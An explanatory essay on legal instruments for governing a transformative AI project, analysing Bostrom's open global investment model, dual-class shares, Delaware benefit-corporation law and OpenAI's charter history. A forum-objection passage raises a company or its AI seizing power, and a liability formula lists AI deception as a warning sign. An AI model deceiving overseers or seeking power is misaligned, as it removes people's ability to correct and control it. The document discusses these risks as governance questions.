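# Treaties, company charters and property rights as ways to govern a transformative AI project

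## What has to be governed, and which legal instruments exist

A transformative AI project is an effort to build artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work. The organisation behind it may be a company, a government department, a consortium of states or some mix of these. Somebody has to own the organisation, direct it and receive what it earns, and writers on AI governance disagree about who that should be.

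The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, ties the term "transformative AI" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. He calls such AI transformative if its full deployment could profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes a more extreme case, in which cheap machines could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and early versions quickly build better ones. This is usually called an intelligence explosion, when AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. The 2018 paper also uses "governance" in a broad sense that suits this subject, covering both the acts of states and the norms and arrangements that come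 from technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations.

### The decisions at stake

Someone must decide which models the project trains and which it releases. In a company, managers under a board make both decisions, and also decide what to sell, to whom, at what price and on what conditions. The host state (the state where the project operates and whose law applies to it) can block these decisions. Training and release need separate rules because an unreleased model may still do research inside the project, and a thief may still copy it.

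The power to stop the work is separate from the power to approve it. A company's board can halt only its own project. Bostrom points out that a leading developer has time to pause for safety work only while its rivals are some way behind, so the right to stop one project may achieve little without some control over the others.

What the models are trained to value also has to be governed. Developers use training to shape which instructions a model follows, which it refuses, and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. These are mostly product choices for a chatbot, but they look more like constitutional ones when systems do much of the work of firms, ministries and armies. If those systems obeyed a chief executive or president without limit, that person would have a workforce that never refused an order. A note in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research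 organisation Forethought, argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

The last category is property. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The profits are a separate asset, and already a large one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

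### Seven instruments

The proposals draw on a few legal instruments, which differ in how they are created, who can change them and who can enforce them.

| Instrument | What creates it | Who can change it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company charter | Founders file it with the state of incorporation | Usually the board and a shareholder vote together | Shareholders, through the courts |
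| Share ownership | The company issues shares under its charter | Holders, by selling; the company, by issuing more | Holders, by voting or suing; securities regulators |
| Trust or nonprofit control | A trust agreement or nonprofit charter, plus a right to choose company directors | Whoever the founding documents name, often the trustees | Courts; for charities, a public official such as a state attorney general |
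| Domestic statute | A legislature | The same legislature | Agencies, prosecutors and courts |
| Contract | Agreement between the parties | The parties together | Courts or arbitrators, when a party complains |
| Treaty | States sign and ratify it | The member states, under its amendment clause | Other members, by protest, retaliation or arbitration |
| International organisation | A treaty that gives it organs, staff and a budget | Member states, under its voting rules | Its own organs, so far as members cooperate |

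A company's charter is its founding document and sets its purpose, share classes and rules of control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, its board must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The people affected cannot sue over that balance, because Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, reserves such suits for shareholders with a minimum holding. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglects its mission, but in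 Delaware they would first have to buy enough stock to qualify.

A share normally carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but companies can separate the two, and they increasingly do. In the United States, 41% of companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

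Trust or nonprofit control can separate control from profit completely, since the controlling body may have no claim on the company's profits. That body usually exercises its power by choosing directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic's trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

Contracts bind only those who sign them, but they can constrain a project more tightly than its charter does. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Contracts also set conditions of use, and Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over military-use agreements earlier in 2026.

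Charters, shares, trusts and contracts all exist under some state's law, which its legislature can change within constitutional limits. A host state therefore has nearly final authority over every private arrangement on its territory. States ordinarily use treaties to make commitments to other states, but treaties bind them only weakly. In American courts, for example, a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty. The other parties can protest or retaliate, but they cannot have the statute struck down.

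### Ownership and conduct

Bostrom observes that who owns and controls an AGI project is only half of its governance. The other half is the rules governments impose on how the sector operates: safety standards for training and deployment, monitoring, consumer protection, and help for displaced workers. Most proposals combine an answer to each half, and their supporters defend the two together, so the distinction is easy to lose.

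Ownership of a project and rules for its conduct can vary independently. American defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin are privately owned and mostly listed on the stock exchange. The United States government typically holds no stake in them, but it still controls them closely. It is their main customer, it grants or withholds security clearances, it places its own staff in their plants, and under the Defense Production Act it can make them put its orders first. By contrast, the state owned all of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but hardly anyone outside the project could check it. In Congress, only a handful of leaders knew that it existed, and Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it after Roosevelt's death.

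Proposals for international bodies divide in the same way. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists eight functions that such bodies might perform. Four concern research and diffusion: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rule-making: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. A body can leave ownership unchanged if it only sets standards and inspects, but it needs to settle who owns any frontier models it develops.

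Some instruments both regulate conduct and determine ownership. A public benefit corporation's duty to weigh the public interest is a rule of conduct inside a document about ownership. A statute that allowed only one licensed company to build AGI would take the form of regulation, but it would also determine who owns the project.

### Who owns the leading developers in late 2026

When Bostrom surveyed the field in June 2025, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta were listed companies with closely held controlling stakes, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were private. He knew of no frontier project run by a national government or an international organisation. Two of the three private developers have since come onto the stock market. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now includes xAI, listed in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. The listing raised $75 billion, which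 rose to $85.7 billion after the underwriters exercised their options.

Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026 with the largest initial offering on record, selling about 980 million shares at $83 to raise $81.3 billion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that it set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors. By The Tech Portal's figures, the shares outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so the offering sold roughly 7% of the company to the public. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of stock at that price, and Lichtenberg names both among the holders of a non-voting class. Anthropic raised a further $26 billion in a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, several of which sell chips or computing to AI developers. These investors do not control the company, because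 a trust elects four of the seven directors and a single share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The founders together own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly an eighth of the company, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

OpenAI remains unlisted under the control of a nonprofit foundation. In June 2026 it was reportedly considering delaying its listing to 2027, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, held out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Altman said in September that the company would not rush. On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI would likely be ready to list in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*). A saver with a brokerage account can already buy shares in most of the leading American developers, but the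 listings have spread profits much more widely than voting power.

### Three tests

Speed is the time from the decision to set up an arrangement to having an institution that can direct staff, computing power and money. It matters because the models may arrive first, and then even a well-designed institution does no good. The measured time depends on where the count starts. Anthropic's shares traded 24 days after it published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, but the company had existed since 2021 and nearly everything that made it work was already in place. Any proposal that reuses existing institutions gets a similar head start, but also inherits their faults.

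Durability is whether the rules survive, and they can fail in three ways. Those with the right to amend the text may change it. Members may leave, as when a state withdraws from a treaty or a company moves its assets and people to another jurisdiction. Or practice may change while the text stays the same, for instance when a board stops using a veto that it still has on paper. Early rules may be bad, so lasting longer is not always better. Forethought argues for explicitly interim arrangements if a project might grow into a world government. An interim agreement runs for a limited time and obliges its parties to negotiate a lasting one. The test for it is whether it holds for its term and is then actually replaced.

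Trustworthiness is whether people who do not control a project can rely on the promises made to them. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but a foreign government or a small shareholder still has to ask what would happen if he changed his mind or lost his post. A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it is impossible or would harm the one who made it.

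Trustworthiness overlaps with durability but is not the same. Bostrom argues that a project must both protect its investors in fact and give them, and above all rival powers, reasonable grounds for confidence beforehand. They use those grounds to decide whether to join, compete or sabotage. A promise that would be kept for a century is durable, but it is not trustworthy in this sense if outsiders have no reason to believe it.

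### The five positions

- A company whose shares are open to investors worldwide, under state regulation. Bostrom proposes this under the name "open global investment".
- A company bound by its charter, a nonprofit or a trust. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic are its main proponents, and both companies practise a version of it.
- A consortium of allied states set up by treaty. The philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.
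- A project owned or directed by one government, often under the label "Manhattan Project for AI". Bostrom names Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as the representative of this view.
- A worldwide body, or a treaty that forbids the project. Ho and colleagues map what international bodies could do; Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a ban.

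## A company whose shares are open to investors worldwide

Under Bostrom's open global investment (OGI) model, one or more companies build AGI, people anywhere in the world may buy their shares, and the host state regulates the companies while promising not to take them over. He calls this "basically the status quo", or more exactly an ideal that the status quo partly matches. The model can therefore be used to guide reform and to argue against proposals that would lead away from it, above all nationalisation. He published the first version in July 2025 and version 1.11, apparently the latest, in August. He offers the model as one option to compare with others and doesn't claim to be strongly convinced that it is the best.

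### How the model works

His fullest example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", which is already publicly traded or goes public with an offering designed to spread ownership widely. Its shares are bought by individuals in many countries and by sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states. Ideally, charities and other independent bodies with a mission to benefit humanity also own a significant stake.

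All shares carry the same claim on profits but different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties might receive Class C shares. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of America's rivals, may also buy shares, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country.

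Cooperating governments help AGI Corp gain and keep a lead. They can give it subsidies and tax breaks, or restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips. The company can also buy those competitors, with the United States agreeing not to enforce its competition law. These measures do not apply if there are several AGI companies. Bostrom also considers that version and does not choose between the two. The company's board meets more often than a normal board and has its own means of oversight.

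The host state keeps its power to regulate the company. It can block an unsafe product, stop work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. But its leaders pledge not to nationalise the company, tax it at confiscatory rates or force foreign shareholders to sell. They repeat these pledges from time to time, and ideally laws and treaties back them up. The company also makes seizure harder, for example by placing data centres in several countries.

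Bostrom doubts that ordinary rule-making could keep up with an intelligence explosion. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field. Officials would therefore have to work very closely with the company, through regular meetings with a government task force, government representatives inside the firm, or a public-private partnership. This is in tension with the promise of independence, since a government involved in every important decision would have little need to nationalise the company. He accepts that shareholders might then need extra protection.

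### Why build on property rights

Bostrom gives three reasons for the model, and the first is the strength of property law. Courts, companies and investors have used it for a long time, so it may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property. Foreign shareholders can sue under it, a remedy that treaty partners lack when Congress overrides a treaty.

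He also wants the owners to have a reason to defend the arrangement. Influential shareholders in many countries would lose money if a government seized the company. When multinationals build expensive infrastructure in countries with weak courts, they similarly bring in prominent local families as co-investors. American defence contractors get political protection partly by spreading their factories across important districts. An AGI company will probably employ few people for its size, and voters may blame it for destroying jobs, so it will need another source of political support. Rival states would also have a lawful way to gain from the project, which might make them a little less inclined to race against or sabotage it.

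The last reason is practical, because the people who run, staff and finance today's AI companies would accept foreign shareholders much more readily than nationalisation, and governments would not have to raise the money. In 2025 the developers had reasons to stay private. Bostrom estimated that complying with stock-market rules would cost a very large firm only about $100 million a year, but listing would also force companies to disclose plans to competitors and expose them to activist investors. He imagined a chief executive explaining on an earnings call that the company had given up billions in profit because of a 40% probability that its models were conscious. One of his remedies was to keep founders in control through special shares, which Anthropic did when it listed in November 2026.

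Listing has therefore proved feasible, but the US government has not yet given the assurances that the model requires, as its treatment of Anthropic, a domestic company, shows. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, a label it usually keeps for companies tied to hostile governments. A California judge called the administration's action unlawful retaliation in August, but a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation in September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO: Oversubscription proves appetite, not understanding* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic warned investors its position on AI safety could bring political backlash or disproportionate regulation.

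### Who gets the profits and who gets the votes

Much depends on the share classes. Suppose AGI Corp has one billion shares, with 900 million in Class A, 95 million in Class B and 5 million in Class C.

| Class | Shares | Share of profits | Votes per share | Total votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 90% | 1 | 900 million | 13.1% |
| B | 95 million | 9.5% | 10 | 950 million | 13.9% |
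| C | 5 million | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5,000 million | 73.0% |

The Class C holders receive half a percent of the profits and cast about 73% of the votes. About 3.43 million Class C shares, which earn 0.34% of the profits, are enough for a majority of all votes. This would be true even if the Class A shares belonged to a hundred million people across every country. To end Class C's majority, the company would have to issue more than 3.15 billion new Class A shares, three and a half times the number it started with.

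To prevent national control, the 20% limit for each country has to apply to votes rather than shares. If it counted shares, citizens of one country could own every Class C share and stay within the limit, because those shares make up only half a percent of the company.

Bostrom writes that profits and votes should ideally both be widely spread, and Class C shares could in principle go to fifty governments or a group of charities. But his own example of who might receive them is founders, and such shares usually go to founders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of the company and casts about 61% of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026, according to The Business Times. Shares with ten votes each are enough to produce that gap. Anthropic's founders went further, because their majority comes from a single share that issuing more stock does not weaken. Any four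 of the seven founders can decide how to vote that share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains.

Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, compared the model with its alternatives and rated the single-company version "low" for concentration of power, against "medium" for the status quo. But the same table lists the host government and the heads of the lab as controlling the project, and omits the shareholders. The low rating is fair if the high-vote shares are widely held, but it would be wrong with the holdings described above.

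### How equal is worldwide shareholding?

Bostrom argues that open investment would also be fairer than a project owned by one nation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient across the world's population would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

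The first number is the Gini coefficient, G = 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the Lorenz curve. The curve plots the fraction of the total held by everyone up to each point when the world's people are ranked from the smallest stake to the largest. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. The curve stays at zero for the other 95.8% and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B = 0.021 and G = 0.958.

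The same steps show that if a fraction p of humanity owns a project equally and everyone else owns nothing, then G = 1 − p. China has about 17% of the world's people, so a project that all Chinese citizens owned equally would score 0.83, much better than worldwide shareholding. That result depends only on the size of China's population, not on its government. A project owned equally by the citizens of the United States and the European Union, together just under 10% of humanity, would score about 0.90, the same as the lower end of Bostrom's estimate for shares. His comparison is therefore an argument against a purely American project, but a weak one against a public project with broader ownership.

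He calls the assumption of equal American stakes optimistic, and it does favour the national project slightly. If the Gini coefficient among the owners is g, the world figure is G = 1 − p(1 − g). With quite unequal American stakes, say g = 0.5, G rises only from 0.958 to 0.979, because so few people are owners that inequality among them hardly changes the total.

The estimate for shares is less secure because nobody has measured it directly. Bostrom starts from the coefficient for world wealth, 0.889 in Credit Suisse's data for 2022, and raises it slightly because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. His adjustment may be too small. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares but only about 35% of its wealth. If a fifth of the world's people own shares, including through pension funds, the formula gives 0.90 to 0.92 only when the coefficient among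 owners is between 0.5 and 0.6. In the United States, the holdings of the top 1% would put it at 0.53 even if the other 99% all owned equal amounts, so the actual figure is higher. A true world figure near 0.96 would not be surprising, and it would eliminate Bostrom's gap.

AGI companies may also have a narrower set of owners than the stock market. Anthropic's founders each kept about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the offering, according to Financial Express, or a little under 2% of the company when all share classes are counted. The world average describes investors who hold shares across the whole market, so it would fit AGI profits only if such investors owned most of the AGI companies.

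Bostrom argues that taxes would widen the gap in favour of open investment, since governments would tax profits and dividends and spend the money on large numbers of people. But he also notes, when comparing his model with an international consortium, that corporate tax goes mainly to the country where the company is incorporated. For an American AGI Corp, most of that revenue would reach the same 4.2% of humanity. Shareholders' own governments would tax dividends and capital gains, which would spread some tax revenue more widely, but how much depends on who owns the shares.

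The comparison is more informative about money than about influence. Someone with a thousandth of the shares gets a thousandth of the dividends, but under majority voting may have no effect on any decision. Savers who hold shares through funds usually leave the voting to the fund manager, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom likens fund managers to elected representatives, although savers can move their money but cannot vote a manager out. On the American side of the comparison, an equal right to vote for president likewise gives a citizen very little say over a secret weapons programme.

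### What American law allows foreign shareholders

Foreigners can usually buy American shares freely, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews purchases that could give a foreign buyer control. As Bostrom describes, the process can block such a purchase, and sometimes even a large minority stake, or impose conditions on it. A 2018 law also lets the committee review smaller stakes in companies with critical technologies if the investor gets a board seat or access to non-public technical information. The committee normally cannot review a purely passive investor's stake if it carries 10% of the votes or less.

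A second set of rules applies to companies that do classified work. To get or keep a security clearance, they have to reduce foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). They can do this by capping foreign ownership, or by limiting foreign investors' votes and what those investors may learn about the company. A third obstacle is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control the sharing of defence technology with foreigners.

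These rules would allow a teacher in Nairobi to own ten shares, but they are much stricter for the investors Bostrom most wants to win over, such as a rival state with a substantial stake. A state fund with 15% of the votes and a board seat would need approval, and if AGI Corp did classified work, the fund might have to give up its votes, its access to information or both. As models become more useful to the armed forces, the rules would cover more of what the company does.

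In Anthropic's share offering, banks turned away orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong or thought them unlikely to receive shares, partly because of ITAR, the US arms export rules, according to unnamed people quoted in Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. The offer to small investors covered only a few Asia-Pacific countries, including Australia and Japan. SpaceX's banks had also excluded mainland Chinese and Hong Kong buyers in June, though those buyers could buy the shares once trading began. The family office of one Chinese technology founder tried to order Anthropic shares through a trust in the British Virgin Islands, and other investors looked at swaps, contracts that pay the return on a share without ownership of it. Such methods might give a rival country's citizens a share of the profits, but they would do little for a rival government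 that wants an openly recognised stake.

To allow the full model, the United States would have to approve foreign holdings in advance up to an agreed limit and make exceptions to its sanctions and arms rules for buyers from rival countries. It would also have to let large foreign shareholders keep their votes while withholding sensitive technical information from them, and give up its power to order them to sell later. Bostrom mentions waivers for countries under sanctions or on bad terms with Washington. But the existing restrictions have a purpose, since a rival government with inside knowledge of a frontier AI model could copy it. And shareholders without that knowledge would vote on safety questions they could not properly judge.

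A limit for each country also doesn't cap total foreign ownership. If every share carried one vote, three foreign countries at the 20% limit would together control the company. The US government could prevent this by keeping the high-vote shares in American hands, but foreign investors would then share in the profits with almost no say in how the company is run.

### Objections, and Bostrom's replies

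LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, republished the paper in August 2025, and readers argued with Bostrom at length in the comments.

#### The poor would have no say

Bostrom agrees that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but suggests they would probably have even less over an American state project or a closely held private company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them and let their members decide how to vote. However, the cost is a serious obstacle. One percent of Anthropic cost about $11 billion at the offer price, more than the yearly budget of many low-income countries, and brought a little under 1% of the votes on most matters. Somebody would have to give poor countries their stakes, and the model has no provision for that.

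#### It would reward those who created the danger

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, wrote that he had declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to add to the risk of catastrophe. He thought adopting the model would mean approving an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that these people had invested under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against taking their gains afterwards. He said governments could still tax them more, for instance with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion or above 1% of GDP, so long as rates stayed well short of 100%. Each of Anthropic's founders kept roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and would not have come near that threshold.

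Other readers proposed remedies. One wanted to dilute the early holders heavily or redistribute their shares. Another suggested that founders bind themselves to giving up part of their power if the founders of rival companies did the same. A further idea was for governments to buy only shares already in circulation, so their money would go to existing holders rather than pay for faster AI development. This would answer Dai's worry about financing the race, but it would increase the windfall for early investors.

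#### Shareholders may reward speed

One critic argued that a company answerable to its shareholders would trade safety for speed whenever competition was close. Bostrom's paper partly answers this objection by pointing out that American boards already have considerable freedom to weigh things other than immediate profit, and that a public benefit corporation has more. The owners of an AGI company would also have to live in the world it produced, so they might care about more than dividends.

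The difficulty is that a shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares, while a disaster could harm everyone. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In the forum debate, one reader proposed to correct the incentive with a liability rule by the economist Robin Hanson. An AI company that caused harm would owe damages of

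D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, F is a multiplier above 1, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. Among the signs are self-improvement, intentional deception and negligent monitoring by the owner. With harm of $1 billion, M at $100 million, F at 2 and three warning signs, the company would owe $8.8 billion. Small accidents would become expensive enough to make owners careful before a large one. The reader added that companies might have to carry insurance for the sums they could not pay. Anthropic's statement suggests that insurers would refuse the largest risks, and a company that cannot insure them would either have to stop or operate without cover.

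Shareholders may not be the main source of pressure to move fast. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, yet the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this, and that it will not slow down alone. Competition seems to be enough to create the pressure. Spreading the shares more widely would not remove that competition, though a single protected company might.

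#### Rivals would not rely on an American company

A reader argued that Donald Trump had made it impossible for the American government to guarantee anything to foreigners. Bostrom thought this was an overstatement, since foreign investors still wanted American assets and the yield on 30-year government bonds was not especially high by historical standards. He added that if investors had lost faith in the government's other promises but still trusted it to honor debts and property rights, that would support his case for building on property law. The reader replied that he had no faith in the country but bought American assets anyway, because he expected the rest of the world to suffer too if it crashed.

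Bond yields are weak evidence of how Washington would treat a rival state's stake in a strategic company during a crisis, because they reflect whether lenders expect the United States to pay all its creditors. The signs so far are not encouraging. Zhou (2026) notes in *The China Clause* that Anthropic listed among its business risks that Washington might restrict AI companies' dealings with China and that Beijing might respond with limits on American models. Bostrom himself expects that China could continue its own projects even if it owned American shares and trusted the promises attached to them. He hopes only that those projects might be somewhat smaller or less urgent.

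Someone else asked whether the model could work with China as the host, given its weaker protection of investors. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would by definition give foreign investors reasonable assurances, so the weaker protection makes that version less likely but not less desirable. This reply is logically sound, but it takes away much of the model's practical appeal, because property law is a reason to prefer the model only in countries where investors already trust that law.

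#### The company or its AI might seize power

The most basic complaint was that the model has no plan for a company that uses AGI to take over, or for an AI that tries to do so by itself. Bostrom conceded that it does not specifically address an AI takeover and called this a problem for all the governance models. He saw an advantage in letting both the company and the host government veto building or releasing a system, whereas in a state project the government alone decides. The government could also watch the company closely for signs of a power grab.

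A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that not every model shares the problem, because an international agreement to halt development would prevent the dangerous systems from being built. Bostrom accepted that his model is the wrong choice for anyone who wants a complete stop. He thinks developers are more likely to succeed in aligning AI (making it pursue the goals they intend) than governments are to shut it down. The case for his model is weaker for readers who think alignment is much harder than he does.

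The two vetoes are an advantage over a project in which a president gives orders that nobody can refuse, but they work only while the company and the government remain independent of each other. Politicians and wealthy investors who own shares have a reason to resist confiscation, which protects the company, but their ownership also weakens that independence because it gives them a reason to resist a safety order that would halt the company's best product. Barring the officials in charge of AI from owning shares would help, but it would also remove some of the allies the company was supposed to gain.

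Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence. He expects fundamental changes after that and hopes AI advisers will help design them. The critic who raised the problem of shareholder pressure doubted that the arrangement would ever end, because an AGI company might by then be powerful enough to protect its own structure. The pledges against confiscation make the arrangement more likely to last, since the proposal gives them no end date. A later government that wanted a different system would have to break the pledges or buy out the owners of the most valuable company in history. A time limit would avoid that, but investors would then know exactly when their protection ends.

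## A company bound by its charter, a nonprofit or a trust

Shareholders in an open company can vote for whatever aims they like, so founders who want to keep a particular mission have to protect that mission from them. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to do this by writing the mission into their companies' founding documents and giving people with no claim on the profits the power to choose directors.

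### The case for binding a company from within

Founders can set up these structures without a new law, a treaty or any government's consent. Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation. It created a special share class for its trust at the close of its third large funding round, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. That took lawyers and the agreement of a fairly small group of investors. If AGI arrives before governments agree on anything, rules like these may be the only ones that bind developers' directors.

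Acting early is also easier, because later investors know the terms before they buy. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) contrasts Anthropic, which set up its control arrangements before selling shares to the public, with the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's founders tried to add such arrangements seven years after listing and are now defending them in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

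The other advantage of a public benefit corporation is that its directors may openly give up profit. Ordinary American boards also have wide discretion to do so, but they lose it when they admit that they are not trying to make money for shareholders. In 2010 the Chancery Court struck down a defence that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted to protect its community culture against eBay, a minority shareholder.

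### How Delaware law enforces a public purpose

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a company to name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Directors must balance those benefits against other interests, but the statute sets no weights. A decision meets this duty if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

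The law lets a board sacrifice profit but very rarely requires it to. Suppose a board has to decide whether to release a model that would bring in $10 billion a year, and its safety staff want six more months of testing. Directors who study the evidence before deciding are legally safe from investors if they wait, and almost as safe from anyone who cares about the mission if they release the model.

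Directors must report to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its purpose, using standards the board chooses. They need not publish the report or let an outsider check it unless the company's own documents require them to.

Under Section 367, stockholders can sue over the balance only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, meeting the $2 million threshold took 24,097 shares, or about 0.0002% of the company. OpenAI is unlisted, so a plaintiff would need the full 2%, which would cost $20 billion at the $1 trillion valuation that Altman has sought, about ten thousand times as much.

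Bostrom's remark that foreign governments could sue is thus roughly right for a listed company but has almost no practical force for an unlisted one. Almost any state can afford $2 million in shares. But it would sue as a stockholder, not on behalf of citizens whom the company had harmed, because directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. If it sued on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, it would also need to have owned shares when the board made the decision. It would then have to show that no sensible person could have approved that decision. Even if it won, it might get only a court order, because the charter can protect directors from paying damages. The charter can do this because a failure to balance interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, unless a director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

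A public purpose makes directors harder to sue in one respect, because stockholders need a minimum holding to bring a derivative suit. Stockholders in an ordinary Delaware company do not, as Open Casebook points out. The legislature has also weakened the public benefit corporation over time. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the threshold to derivative suits, while the current text extends it to suits of every kind. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), a company needed the votes of two thirds of its shares to drop its public purpose. Legislators repealed that rule in 2020, and a board proposal and a simple majority are now enough unless the company's charter requires more.

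### OpenAI's promises and what became of them

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its April 2018 charter, a statement of principles, it said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

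No other leading developer has promised as much. But OpenAI's leaders would decide whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to building AGI, and no outsider would have a clear right to challenge their decision. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, although Anthropic, one of its closest rivals, was built around AI safety by founders who left OpenAI in 2020.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money from investors while limiting what they could earn. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Microsoft later committed about $13 billion and supplied most of the computing power.

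On 17 November 2023 the board used its main power when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave no details and had told Microsoft only shortly beforehand. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. They also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The directors approached Anthropic about a merger, which came closer to the idea behind the 2018 clause than anything before or since, but Anthropic declined. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

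The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but too quickly, without a full inquiry or warning to key stakeholders. It also found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal. The old board therefore had the legal power to make the decision but could not make it last a week.

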